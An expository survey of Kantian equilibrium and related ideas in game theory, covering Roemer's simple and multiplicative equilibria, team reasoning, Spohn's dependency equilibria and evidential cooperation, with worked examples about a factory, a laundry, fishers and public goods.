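This shows only that no other pattern of fishing would be better for everyone as long as each fisher keeps her own catch. Roemer shows that if the fishers are identical, no redistribution of the fish would help either. When all n of them fish an hour longer, the total catch grows by n times the lake's marginal yield, and each keeps 1/n of the increase. Each therefore weighs an hour of her effort against the fish that one more hour of work adds to the total catch. A fisher who acts alone weighs it against her own extra catch, some of which the others would otherwise have caught.

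A simple Kantian equilibrium doesn't always mean full cooperation. Suppose we change the circle-and-square game so that choosing square against circle pays €25 rather than €15. If both players choose circle with probability p, each expects 6 + 14p − 10p² euros. This is largest at p = 0.7, where each expects €10.90, compared with €10 if both always choose circle. They do better by sometimes letting one exploit the other, because each is as likely to benefit from this as to suffer from it.

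### Four ways to fail

Simple Kantian equilibrium is undefined in the discrete game. The factory and the laundry have no action in common, so Vᵢ(E, E) has no value for any E.

The battle of the sexes has a common strategy space but no simple Kantian equilibrium. Ann and Ben want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the dance and Ben prefers the boxing. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

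| | Ben goes to the dance | Ben goes to the boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the dance** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to the boxing** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Ann most wants both of them to go to the dance, and Ben most wants both to go to the boxing. If each acts on that wish, they spend the evening apart and get nothing. Randomising doesn't help, because Ann would still want both to choose the dance for certain, and Ben would still want both to choose the boxing.

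Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre describe a chicken game in which the players agree on a simple Kantian equilibrium that is bad for both of them. They leave two of the payoffs open, and if we set both at 100, as they suggest, the game fits their example of hunting and gathering.

| | Other chooses circle | Other chooses square |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose circle** | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| **You choose square** | 100, 100 | 6, 6 |

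Both players prefer "everyone chooses circle" to "everyone chooses square", so circle is the simple Kantian equilibrium. Each gets 10, rather than the 100 they would get by choosing differently from each other. Roemer's theorem doesn't apply because the game isn't monotone. The other player's switch from circle to square helps you if you choose circle and hurts you if you choose square. If the players can randomise, the best common strategy is to choose circle about 51% of the time. Each then expects about 54, because they still make the same choice about half the time.

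Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that Kant wrote about universal maxims rather than universal actions, and that the maxim here could be "do the opposite of what your opponent does". This maxim is efficient, but two people who choose at the same time can't both follow it unless something else determines who does what.

The result can also depend on which actions count as the same, as in the version of the discrete game where the laundry cannot move. If filtering is matched with paying, the simple Kantian equilibrium is for the factory to filter and the laundry to pay, with payoffs of (1, 2). If filtering is matched with paying nothing, the players prefer different cells on the diagonal, so no simple Kantian equilibrium exists. If each acts on its own preference anyway, the factory dumps, the laundry pays nothing, and both get 0.

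### "My favourite" and "the other's favourite"

Roemer made use of this freedom in the battle of the sexes. Instead of naming the actions after the events, he named them after the players' tastes, which gives this table:

| | Ben picks his favourite | Ben picks Ann's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann picks her favourite** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann picks Ben's favourite** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The players' options and payoffs haven't changed, but the game is now symmetric. Both players get nothing in either diagonal cell, so they do better by randomising. If each picks their preferred event with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 2p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, which gives each player 3/4.

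Relabelling therefore produces an equilibrium where there was none. Both players do slightly better in it than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where each picks their favourite event with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. It is still inefficient, since both would do better by going to the dance together, which gives them 2 and 1. If they could choose the event by a shared coin toss, each would expect 3/2.

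In Roemer's version of the game, going alone to one's favourite event is worth 1, while going together is worth 3 at one's favourite event and 2 at the other. Without randomising, the relabelled game has an equilibrium in which each player goes alone to their favourite event, although both would prefer going together to either event. With randomising, each picks their favourite event with probability 5/8 and has an expected payoff of about 1.56. In the corresponding Nash equilibrium, the probability is 3/4 and the expected payoff is 1.5, so Kantian players choose the other's favourite event somewhat more often.

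The philosopher Natalie Gold objects that two people perform "the same action" only under some description of what they do. She takes the point from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which discusses two people whose telephone call is cut off. They can talk again if exactly one of them calls back. They have to do different things if the actions are "call back" and "wait", but the same thing if the actions are "call back if and only if you made the original call" and "call back if and only if you didn't". Lewis refused to define coordination as doing what the others do, because some of the descriptions under which people do the same thing are contrived. Roemer's equilibrium requires somebody to choose a description under which the players' actions can be the same.

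Gold doubts that this will be easy in more complicated games. If Ann and Ben face the same choice every week, they could take turns, but that rule doesn't settle whether they start with the dance or the boxing. They could also change every two weeks, and there are endlessly many other rules that both could follow. She warns that an economist who is free to pick the rule after seeing the behaviour can explain any behaviour as Kantian. This is awkward for Roemer because he makes much the same complaint about economists who explain cooperation by adding new motives to people's preferences.

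Even in a single round, there are m! ways to pair the actions of two players who have m actions each, which is 6 ways for three actions and 120 for five. Every cell of the table lies on the diagonal under at least one pairing. In the chicken game, swapping one player's labels puts both cells worth 100 on the diagonal.

Roemer's relabelling isn't arbitrary, though, because it makes the game symmetric. We could accept only descriptions that make a game symmetric, at least in how the players rank the outcomes. In the factory and laundry game without moving, we would then match filtering with paying. Each player would most like to receive a favour without returning it, then to exchange favours, then for neither to do a favour, and last to do a favour for nothing in return. The other matching doesn't produce the same ranking for both. But if the laundry can move, it has three actions to the factory's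 two, and no description makes the game symmetric.

### Classes of equivalent contributions

In *Voluntary provision of a public good and individual morality*, Bilodeau and Gravel (2004) allowed players to differ in both their strategy sets and their preferences. They replaced "the same action" with a moral equivalence between different people's actions, which they called a system of moral universalisation in an earlier version of the paper (1997). A moral maxim assigns each player one action, which should be the best one for her if everyone else responded with the equivalent actions.

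For this to work, each player needs to know exactly what the others would do in response to each of her actions. Grillo states this condition in a definition that builds on theirs. He calls a likeness relation *tight* if each action of each player has exactly one equivalent for every other player. The discrete game can't have a tight relation, because the factory has two actions and the laundry has three.

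A looser relation does work there. Suppose filtering is equivalent to paying, and dumping is equivalent both to staying without paying and to moving. The factory prefers filtering, which gives it 1 rather than 0, and the laundry prefers paying, which gives it 2 rather than 0 or 1. They reach (1, 2), but only because the factory gets 0 from dumping whether the laundry stays without paying or moves. If the factory's payoff differed between these two cases, it would need another rule for deciding which one to expect.

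Bilodeau and Gravel found that even with an equivalence between actions, a game may have no Kantian norm, or only an inefficient one. If we match actions by name, the battle of the sexes has no Kantian norm, and the chicken game has only an inefficient one. For public goods, however, they found that at least one Kantian norm exists and that every such norm is efficient.

We can see why such norms are efficient by extending the calculation for Laffont's identical people. Suppose that one more euro from the first player counts as equivalent to k more euros from the second. The first player then expects each extra euro she gives to bring in 1 + k euros, so she stops when another euro of public good is worth 1/(1 + k) to her. The second expects each of her own euros to bring in 1 + 1/k, so she stops when it is worth k/(1 + k). These two values add up to 1, the cost of another euro of public good,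 whatever k is. (This assumes that both contribute something, that neither gives away everything, and that the equivalence has no sudden jumps.)

Bilodeau and Gravel's existence result is connected to the *Lindahl equilibrium*, in which each person pays a personal price per unit of the public good, the prices add up to its unit cost, and everybody wants the same amount at these prices. They prove that, under some technical conditions, people's contributions can be grouped into equivalence classes for which everyone chooses her Lindahl contribution.

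The connection is simplest if two contributions are equivalent whenever they are in the same proportion as the personal prices. A player with price pᵢ who contributes zᵢ then expects a total of zᵢ/pᵢ, which is what zᵢ would buy her in Lindahl's scheme. She therefore faces the same choice and makes the same contribution. But this rule can match one player's contribution with more than another player has. In that case, an equivalence that covers every possible contribution has to depart from these proportions somewhere and still keep the Lindahl contributions as everyone's best choice. The theorem shows that such an equivalence exists, but it gives no independent reason to regard the matched contributions as morally equivalent.

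In Grillo's main example, two players have the same payoff Z·x as before, but their incomes are 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 2. If each player considers only equal contributions, the poorer one maximises 2z(1 − z) and wants both to give 0.5. The richer one maximises 2z(3 − z) and wants both to give 1.5, which is more than the poorer one has. Even if the richer player considers only amounts that both can afford, she wants both to give 1, so they still disagree.

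The two players agree if equivalent contributions are equal shares of income, so that the richer player always contributes three times as much as the poorer one. Both then want everyone to give half their income. The contributions are 0.5 and 1.5, the total is 2, and the outcome is efficient. It is also the Lindahl equilibrium, with prices of 1/4 and 3/4, and Roemer's idea of scaling everyone's contributions by a common factor gives the same outcome.

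| | Contributions (poorer, richer) | Total | Payoffs (poorer, richer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, 2.25 |
| **Equal shares of income** | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | 1, 3 |

The poorer player does worse than if nobody had tried to cooperate, because at the Nash equilibrium she gives nothing and benefits from what the richer player pays. The richer player gives 1.5 in both cases, so the only change is that the poorer player gives half her income. Grillo regards this as a serious flaw, because he takes cooperation to mean that everyone benefits. Since the poorer player can get more than 1 without anyone's cooperation, it is hard to see why she would accept the norm for her own sake, even if one thinks the Nash equilibrium is a poor standard of fairness because she benefits there without contributing.

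In Laffont's model, symmetry ensured that players made matching choices and gained equally. In this example, the equivalence ensures only that both players choose matching contributions, and just one of them gains.

The continuous game isn't a public-good game, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but we can try the same method. Suppose that abating a tonnes is equivalent to paying k·a thousand euros. The factory's payoff is then ka − a²/2, which is highest at a = k. The laundry's is 6a − a² − ka, which is highest at a = (6 − k)/2. These amounts are equal only if k = 2, which gives 2 tonnes of abatement, a payment of 4 and payoffs of (2, 4). This outcome is efficient and better for both than the Nash equilibrium. The instruction "choose the same number" therefore leads to a simple Kantian equilibrium if and only if the laundry counts its money in units of €2,000.

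The equivalence doesn't have to be proportional. Suppose abating a tonnes is equivalent to paying c + 2a, a fixed sum plus 2 per tonne. Both players still want 2 tonnes, because the fixed sum is the same however much the factory abates. The payoffs are 2 + c for the factory and 4 − c for the laundry. With c = 1 each gets 3, as in Nash's bargaining solution, and with c = 3 the factory gets 5 and the laundry 1. All of these outcomes are efficient, but the division of the gains depends entirely on which payments we treat as equivalent to which amounts of abatement.

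## Team reasoning and correlated choices, 1993 to 2023

Bilodeau and Gravel kept the instruction to do the same thing and added a rule for what counts as the same. Two other ideas drop the instruction. In *team reasoning*, people ask what they should do together, and each then does her part. In *evidential reasoning*, a person asks what she can infer about others' choices from her own. Both apply to a factory and a laundry that have no action in common, but team reasoning requires an objective for the team, and evidential reasoning requires beliefs about how the two choices are connected.

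### Asking what we should do

In *Thinking as a Team* (1993), the economist Robert Sugden started from the fact that many thousands of people voluntarily pay for charities and public goods, which doesn't look like self-interest. He and Michael Bacharach, whose book *Beyond Individual Choice* appeared in 2006, became the main developers of team reasoning.

The simplest test case for team reasoning is a game called Hi-Lo. In the version in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2017), two players each choose Hi or Lo. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. Hi is the obvious choice, and over 90% of people in experiments make it. But both choosing Lo is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to choose Lo does best to choose Lo too, and standard game theory does not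 rule it out.

*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) sets out how a member of a group can reason about which action to choose. She takes it to be common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with the group, that each wants some quantity U to be as large as possible, and that one profile of actions makes U larger than any other does. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) She concludes that she should choose her part of that profile. A profile takes one action from each member's own set, so the argument works just as well when one member filters and the other pays as when both choose Hi.

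In a review of Roemer's *How we cooperate*, Gold suggests that we could see Roemer's Kantian players as team reasoners who consider only the profiles in which everyone acts alike. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* similarly concludes that Kantian equilibria are a proper subset of team-reasoning equilibria. Considering only the profiles in which everyone acts alike is useful to Roemer because all players in a symmetric game rank those profiles in the same order. Without this restriction, the players may rank the profiles differently, and the team needs an objective of its own.

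Team reasoning differs from altruism. Karpus and Radzvilas point out that in Hi-Lo, giving both players the team's ranking of the outcomes changes nothing, because they already have it. The discrete game also shows the difference if the factory and the laundry both care only about their total payoff. At dump and move the total is 1, and it falls to 0 or −1 if either of them alone does something else. Two perfect altruists could therefore get stuck there, because neither can raise the total by acting alone, even though a total of 3 is possible. A team reasoner avoids this by comparing whole profiles.

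### What the team should want

Early work on team reasoning used the total payoff as its example of an objective. In the discrete game, two profiles tie for the highest total, filter and pay (1 + 2) and filter and pay nothing (−2 + 5). Gold and Sugden's argument requires a unique best profile, so it yields no conclusion here. The factory could still work out that it should filter, since that is its part in both profiles. The laundry wouldn't know whether to pay, and if it paid nothing, the factory would end up with −2.

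The tie also depends on the units of payoff. If we double the laundry's payoffs, "filter and pay nothing" has the higher total, 8 to 5. If we double the factory's instead, "filter and pay" has the higher total, 4 to 1. A team that adds up payoffs therefore has to make an interpersonal comparison, unless the payoffs are amounts of money.

Even if the team can make that comparison, maximizing the total may require one player to sacrifice her own payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and raise one player's payoff from exploiting the other to 5, while the exploited player gets 0. The largest total is now 5 rather than 4, so the team tells one member to let herself be exploited. The players can't share the gain afterwards, because a game that allowed sharing would have to include it among its actions.

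Bacharach required only that the team's choice be Pareto-efficient, which rules out dump and move but doesn't choose among the three efficient cells of the discrete game. Sugden's criterion is *mutual benefit*. In Karpus and Radzvilas's account of it, every player must get at least as much as she could guarantee herself whatever the others did, and her payoff must depend on everyone's taking part. The factory can guarantee itself 0 and the laundry 1. Only filter and pay meets both conditions. Filter and pay nothing fails because it gives the factory −2. Dump and move gives both players what they could guarantee themselves, but it fails because the laundry gets 1 if it moves, whatever the factory does, so its payoff doesn't depend on the factory's taking part.

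The criterion is less decisive in the continuous game. If the factory abates 1 tonne for €1,000, it gets 0.5 and the laundry gets 4. Each can guarantee itself only 0, so the outcome is mutually beneficial, though it is inefficient. Karpus and Radzvilas note that Sugden's criterion admits inefficient outcomes and doesn't rank the ones it admits. They propose that a team maximise a measure of mutual advantage designed to require no interpersonal comparison of payoffs. Nash's product of gains would also serve as a team objective, and it selects an outcome in both games.

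Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, no longer looks for a quantity that teams maximise. In his account, team members pursue common interests and can coordinate by following existing practices. If laundries in the valley usually pay €4,000 for 2 tonnes of abatement, the factory and the laundry can follow that practice and both gain. If the usual price were €7,000, both would still gain, but the laundry's gain would be €1,000 rather than €4,000.

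### When people think as a team

A theory of team reasoning also has to explain when people do it. Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50% of people typically cooperate in anonymous, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money. If all the cooperators are team reasoners, about half the population isn't, at least in that setting. *Team reasoning*, a review, suggests connecting the theory with psychological work on group identification and on how much weight people give to others' payoffs.

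A player who is wrong about who is on the team can do worse by cooperating. If the laundry pays, it gets 2 if the factory filters and −3 if it dumps, whereas moving gives it a certain 1. Paying is therefore worse than moving unless the factory is at least 80% likely to filter. Filtering gives the factory more than the 0 it gets at the Nash equilibrium only if the laundry is more than 2/3 likely to pay. In Sugden's version of the theory, a person may do her part only if she has assurance that the others are also reasoning as a team. In other versions, some players reason for themselves, and the rest follow the plan that is best given this.

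For Gold and Sugden, "we should filter and pay" and "I should dump" follow from different premises, so the first doesn't refute the second. Each set of premises includes a claim about who is acting, the group or a single player, and nobody can reason from both claims at once. This avoids a contradiction, but it also means that the group argument gives a factory no reason to filter unless the factory sees itself and the laundry as "we". Two firms in dispute over a river may have little reason to see themselves that way.

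### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wanted to justify cooperation to a player who reasons as an individual. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), Spohn recalls that he had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's choice gives her no information about what the others will choose. Spohn allows any joint probability distribution p over the strategy profiles, including one that makes the players' choices statistically dependent. He interprets the probabilities as beliefs. Player i's *conditional expected payoff* from action x is

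Eᵢ(x) = Σ p(s₋ᵢ | x) · uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do, and p(s₋ᵢ | x) is the probability that they do s₋ᵢ given that she does x. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action that a player takes with positive probability has at least as high a conditional expected payoff as each of her other actions.

Spohn's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if one player exploits the other. In one family of dependency equilibria, each player cooperates with probability x. If she cooperates, the other does so with probability (1 + x)/2, and if she defects, with probability x/2. Her expected payoff is 2(1 + x)/2 from cooperating and 3x/2 + (1 − x/2) from defecting. Both equal 1 + x, so she is indifferent. At x = 0 both players always defect, which is the Nash equilibrium,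 and get 1 each. At x = 1 both always cooperate and get 2 each, and no other dependency equilibrium is better for either player.

*Correlated equilibrium*, an older concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann, also allows dependent choices, but it doesn't support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A random device selects a strategy profile, and each player learns only her own part. In equilibrium, no player would gain by disobeying while the others obeyed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player told to cooperate would always gain by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

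The conditional probabilities in this definition are undefined when an action has probability zero. If both players always cooperate, the probability that one cooperates given that the other defects is 0/0. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions that converge to p and give every profile positive probability. He calculates the conditional payoffs in each distribution and applies his condition to their limits. If the condition holds for at least one such sequence, p is a dependency equilibrium. Because these cases remain awkward, *Dependency equilibria: Boundary cases and their real algebraic geometry* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions for them.

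### The two pure equilibria of the discrete game

For each of the six cells of the discrete game, we can now check whether the distribution that gives it probability 1 is a dependency equilibrium.

Four cells fail whatever sequence we choose, because a conditional expected payoff is an average of payoffs in the table and can't be lower than the smallest of them. Dumping always gives the factory at least 0, but the factory gets −2 in the two cells where it filters without being paid, so those cells fail. Moving always gives the laundry 1, but the laundry gets 0 and −3 in the two cells where it stays and the factory dumps, so those cells fail too.

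The combination of dump and move is a dependency equilibrium because it is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. The players need only believe that their choices are independent.

Filter and pay needs beliefs under which the choices depend on each other. For a small number ε, let the probabilities be as follows.

| | Laundry pays nothing | Laundry pays | Laundry moves |
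|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory dumps** | ε² | ε² | ε |
| **Factory filters** | ε³ | the rest | ε² |

As ε goes to 0, the probability that the factory filters and the laundry pays goes to 1. If the factory dumps, the laundry has almost certainly moved, and the factory's conditional payoff is 3ε/(1 + 2ε), which goes to 0. Its payoff from filtering goes to 1. If the laundry pays nothing, the factory has almost certainly dumped, and the laundry's conditional payoff is 5ε/(1 + ε), which also goes to 0. The laundry gets 1 from moving, and its payoff from paying goes to 2. Filtering and paying are therefore the best actions in the limit, so the profile is a dependency equilibrium.

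Other dependency equilibria spread the probability over several cells. For example, filter and pay can have probability 4/7, dump and move 2/7, and dump and pay 1/7, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1 from either of the actions it might take. No dependency equilibrium is better for either player than filter and pay, which gives the factory 1 and the laundry 2. If the factory filters with positive probability, its equilibrium payoff equals its conditional payoff from filtering, which is at most 1. If it never filters, the laundry moves and the factory gets 0. Similarly, the laundry gets at most 2 if it pays with positive probability. If it never pays, the factory dumps and the laundry gets 1.

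Spohn proved that any pure profile is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The concept is therefore very permissive. If we extend it to the continuous game, it allows every combination of abatement and payment that gives both players at least 0, including the inefficient exchange of 1 tonne for €1,000.

### Evidence from unlike choices

Spohn's players follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action with the highest conditional expected payoff. The philosopher Brad Armendt traces the formula to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work. Hofstadter's superrational players can use the same formula, together with the belief that everyone will choose alike. Spohn discusses a closely related belief, the mirror principle, according to which two people in the same decision situation act the same way. He objects that the principle is hard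 to apply in asymmetric situations, and his own concept doesn't need symmetry.

The conditions under which filtering and paying are best can be stated without a likeness relation. If the laundry pays with probability α when the factory filters and β when it dumps, the factory gets 3α − 2 from filtering and 3β from dumping, so filtering is better if α exceeds β by more than 2/3. Paying is best for the laundry if the factory would then filter with a probability above 4/5, and if that probability is also more than 3/5 higher than it would be if the laundry stayed and paid nothing.

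The beliefs still connect filtering with paying and dumping with moving, much as a likeness relation would. But a likeness relation is a moral or conventional rule, whereas a belief about probabilities can be mistaken, and the players need evidence for it. Two artificial agents with identical source code have clear evidence, because the same program in the same situation gives the same output. A factory manager knows far less about what her decision to filter indicates about a laundry's decision to pay.

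Spohn looks for the connection in a common cause. Suppose both managers grew up with a local custom that polluters filter and their neighbours pay. The custom would shape how each sees the situation, so a manager who found herself inclined to filter would have some reason to expect payment. This is plausible for neighbours with a shared history. But to reach the factory's threshold, the custom would have to make the probability of payment differ by more than 2/3 between a factory that follows it and one that doesn't.

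### Bargaining with agents one will never meet

Some researchers apply evidential reasoning to agents that have no shared history. This idea, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, goes back to a 2017 paper by Caspar Oesterheld, and Treutlein (2023) formalises it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations that can't affect one another. Some of their members may reason much as humans do but value different things, and may care about what happens outside their own region. If a human devotes some resources to these others' goals, her choice is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are doing something comparable for hers.

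Cooperation is easier to justify when there are many players. Treutlein gives an example with two types of player, each equally likely. A cooperative action produces 2 for every player of either type, and a selfish one produces 3 for players of one's own type and nothing for the other type. Players of the same type always act alike, and the two types' choices match perfectly. With two players, cooperating gives an expected payoff of 4, and acting selfishly gives 4.5. With ten others, cooperating gives 22 and acting selfishly 18, because a player who cooperates gives up 1 from their own action, but their choice indicates that the others will cooperate too, which adds an expected 5.

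The agents also have to know which compromise to make. Oesterheld suggested maximising a weighted sum of all the agents' utilities, after rescaling each agent's utilities so that they vary equally. Treutlein shows that, under certain conditions, the outcome is efficient only if all the agents use the same weights. If their weights differ, they can gain by trading. For example, if Alice can turn 1 unit of her own payoff into 2 for Bob, and Bob can turn 1 of his into 1 for Alice, then Alice can give up 1 and Bob 1.5, which leaves each of them 0.5 better off.

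Oesterheld's rescaling happens to work in the discrete game. If we treat all six cells as equally likely, the factory's payoffs vary less than the laundry's and so get more weight. This breaks the tie in favour of filter and pay. In Treutlein's counterexample, one player can give the other 3 by giving up 1 herself, and the other can give nothing in return. Both players' utilities vary equally, so the gift maximises the sum, but it leaves the giver worse off than if she had not joined the compromise.

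Treutlein therefore uses bargaining theory, although nobody in this setting can bargain. He argues that if a solution follows from a few plausible axioms, separate reasoners might all find it and expect the others to find it. In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. An agent who spends x units on Alice's goals gives her x, and one who spends x units on Bob's goals gives him √(2x). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2. In Nash's solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8.

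Treutlein extends Spohn's theorem to many players who are uncertain about each other's values and options. It follows that Nash's bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium if the players would otherwise be at a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses beliefs like those in the table above, under which any player's departure from the compromise is evidence that the others have gone back to acting for themselves. The theorem shows that such beliefs are consistent, but not that a reasonable agent would hold them.

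Treutlein says he doesn't examine where the dependencies between agents come from, but he explains why the question is difficult. To find out what her choice indicates, an agent has to predict what a similar but not identical reasoner would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that reasoner is trying to predict what she will do. She can't settle the conditional probabilities before choosing, because a commitment she makes while working them out may change what she should expect the other reasoner to do.

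The bargaining model also has gaps. Because the players don't negotiate, the disagreement point isn't obvious, and if they can choose it as a threat, the solution may leave someone worse off than at a Nash equilibrium. A subgroup may also do better by making its own compromise. The gains shrink if agents of each type think the other types are rare. If returns grow with the square root of resources, halving the believed frequency of the other types cuts the gains to roughly a quarter.

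### The causal objection

Under *causal decision theory*, a player judges an action by its effects and ignores what the action is merely evidence for. The factory's choice doesn't affect whether the laundry pays, so the factory should dump, which is better for it whatever the laundry does. On this view, a factory that filters in order to have evidence that it will be paid gives up 2 and does nothing to cause the payment.

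Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense". Bob's choice could depend on Ann's if he saw hers first, but for each to depend on the other would require a causal loop. Economists had already rejected a similar idea, the theory of conjectural variations, in which each of two firms assumes that its rival will respond to its output even though both choose simultaneously.

He replies that a common cause can make two choices dependent when neither affects the other. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, keep the assumption that the players' choices are causally independent and drop only the assumption of probabilistic independence. This answers the charge of a causal loop, but it doesn't yet show that a player should act on the correlation, since a causal decision theorist can accept that the correlation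 exists and still recommend dumping.

To take that further step, Spohn looks at the decision situation itself, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead a person to act. An agent who reflects on her situation can include it in her model as a cause connected with the other player's situation. According to Spohn, she is free to break the connection and defect, or to maintain it, which gives her a reason to cooperate. A critic will ask why she shouldn't break it once the other player's choice is settled. The answer depends on whether she can break it without doing what we would have expected from the other player's situation, and Spohn's 2007 paper only sketches an argument that she can't.

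Someone who is unsure which theory is right might weight each theory's verdict by her confidence in it. Treutlein mentions that this could favour cooperation in a large universe even if she gives evidential decision theory little credence, because much more is at stake if that theory is true. For the factory, the stakes under the two theories are closer. Given the beliefs that support filter and pay, filtering is better by 1 under evidential decision theory, and dumping is better by 2 under causal decision theory. The factory should therefore filter only if it is more than two-thirds confident in the evidential theory.

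## Scaling actions instead of copying them, 2010 to 2026

Team reasoning and evidential reasoning both give up the instruction to act alike. Roemer kept the instruction but applied it to changes in people's actions. Each player asks whether she would like everybody to do 10% more or 10% less than they do now. The owners of a fast boat and a slow one can both fish 10% less. A factory can also clean up 10% more waste while a laundry pays 10% more, although Roemer did not design the theory for such a pair.

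### A common percentage

Suppose each player's action is a non-negative number. A profile E = (E₁, …, Eₙ) is a *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium* if no player would want to multiply everybody's action by the same factor. For every player i and every factor r ≥ 0,

Vᵢ(E₁, …, Eₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(rE₁, …, rEₙ).

Roemer reached this definition through his work on socialism. In 1993, he and the economist Joaquim Silvestre proved that a wide range of economies have an efficient allocation in which people receive output in proportion to their labour. A few years later, he noticed that nobody in such an allocation would want to rescale everyone's labour by the same factor. He thought of simple Kantian equilibrium, which now looks like the natural starting point, only about twenty years after that.

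The definition is useful when people differ. Suppose two people fish a lake where each unit of effort catches 12 − E fish, where E is their total effort. Effort lowers the first fisher's payoff by E₁²/2 and the second's by E₂², both measured in fish, so the second finds fishing harder. They would prefer different common effort levels, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium. But if the first fishes 3 units and the second 1.5, multiplying both efforts by r gives the first a payoff of 36r − 18r² and the second 18r − 9r². Both payoffs are largest at r = 1, where they are 18 and 9, so neither fisher wants to scale both efforts up or down.

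If each acts alone, the two fishers fish about 3.27 and 2.18 units and get payoffs of 16.07 and 9.52. The Kantian equilibrium raises the total payoff from 25.59 to 27, but the second fisher loses because she cuts her effort by almost a third, while the first cuts his by only 8%. One player also loses in the two-income public-good game, where the multiplicative equilibrium is the Lindahl outcome that left the poorer player worse off.

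### Why the equilibrium is efficient

Roemer proved that a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is efficient if every player's action is positive. Suppose that E is such an equilibrium in a game where each player gains when others do more, and that another profile F leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off.

Let r be the largest ratio of any player's action in F to her action in E, and let Julia be a player with that ratio. If we multiply everybody's action in E by r, Julia does the same as in F, and the others do at least as much as in F. If any of them does more, Julia is better off than in F, and therefore better off than in E, so she would have wanted to scale everyone's action by r. If none of them does more, F is simply E scaled by r, and whoever gains from F would have wanted that scaling. Both cases contradict the assumption that E is an equilibrium.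 For a lake, where each player gains when others do less, the same argument works with the smallest ratio.

In the corresponding proof for simple Kantian equilibrium, we had to identify the person who fishes least, which requires a common measure of fishing. Here we compare each action only with another level of the same action, so one player's ratio can be calculated from amounts in tonnes and another's from amounts in euros.

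The proof has two limits. If nobody does anything, multiplying by r changes nothing, so complete inaction always counts as a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, however bad it is. In games where players gain when others do more, the proof also requires that the players be able to scale up by r, which can fail if somebody is already doing as much as she can.

### The rule has to fit the way people share

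In this proof, an outcome is efficient if no other efforts would be better for everyone while each fisher keeps her own catch. The outcome in the example is also efficient if the fishers can give each other fish. When both raise their effort by 1%, their shares of the catch stay the same, so the first fisher supplies two-thirds of the extra effort and gets two-thirds of the extra fish. Each fisher therefore weighs the cost of another unit of effort against what that unit adds to the total catch, as efficiency requires.

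Hunters who divide their catch equally need a different rule. In an *additive Kantian equilibrium*, which Silvestre suggested in 2004, no player would want everyone's action to rise or fall by the same amount. In Roemer's example, a hunter who would like a two-hour nap asks how he would feel if every hunter took one. If two hunters each add a unit of effort, each gets half of what the two units produce, so each weighs a unit of effort against the full product of one unit.

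If our two fishers shared their catch equally, the additive equilibrium would again have them work 3 and 1.5 units, with payoffs of about 12.4 and 14.6. If they keep their own catches and reason additively, they work about 2.53 and 1.89 units and get payoffs of 15.96 and 10.77. No other efforts would make both better off as long as each keeps their own catch. But both would be better off if they worked 3 and 1.5 units and the first gave the second 1.9 fish.

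Roemer (2012), in *Kantian optimization*, put the two rules into one family. A *Kantian variation* is a function φ(x, r) that gives the new level of an action x when everybody makes the change r. It must satisfy φ(x, 1) = x, so r = 1 means no change. The family is

φ(x, r) = rx + (r − 1)β,

where β is a fixed number. Setting β = 0 gives multiplication, and the rule approaches addition as β grows without limit. Since φ(x, r) + β = r(x + β), players who use this rule multiply their actions by r after measuring them from a zero that lies β below doing nothing.

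Each β has a matching way to share output. Person i receives the fraction (Eᵢ + β)/(E + nβ) of the total, where E is the sum of all n efforts. This divides part of the output in proportion to effort and the rest equally. For the two fishers, β = 2.25 divides half the catch in proportion to effort and half equally. Nobody can work out this split in advance, because it depends on how much they fish in equilibrium.

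Roemer proved that each variation in the family gives an efficient result with its matching sharing rule. Apart from rules with a negative β, for which an equilibrium may not exist, no other rule based on efforts alone works with any Kantian variation. Some other rules work if they can also depend on how productive the hunt is. For example, two hunters could add to their equal shares a transfer that depends only on the difference between their efforts. If both hunt for an extra hour, that difference stays the same, so the transfer doesn't affect their reasoning. By contrast, no sharing rule makes Nash equilibrium efficient in every such economy with finitely many people.

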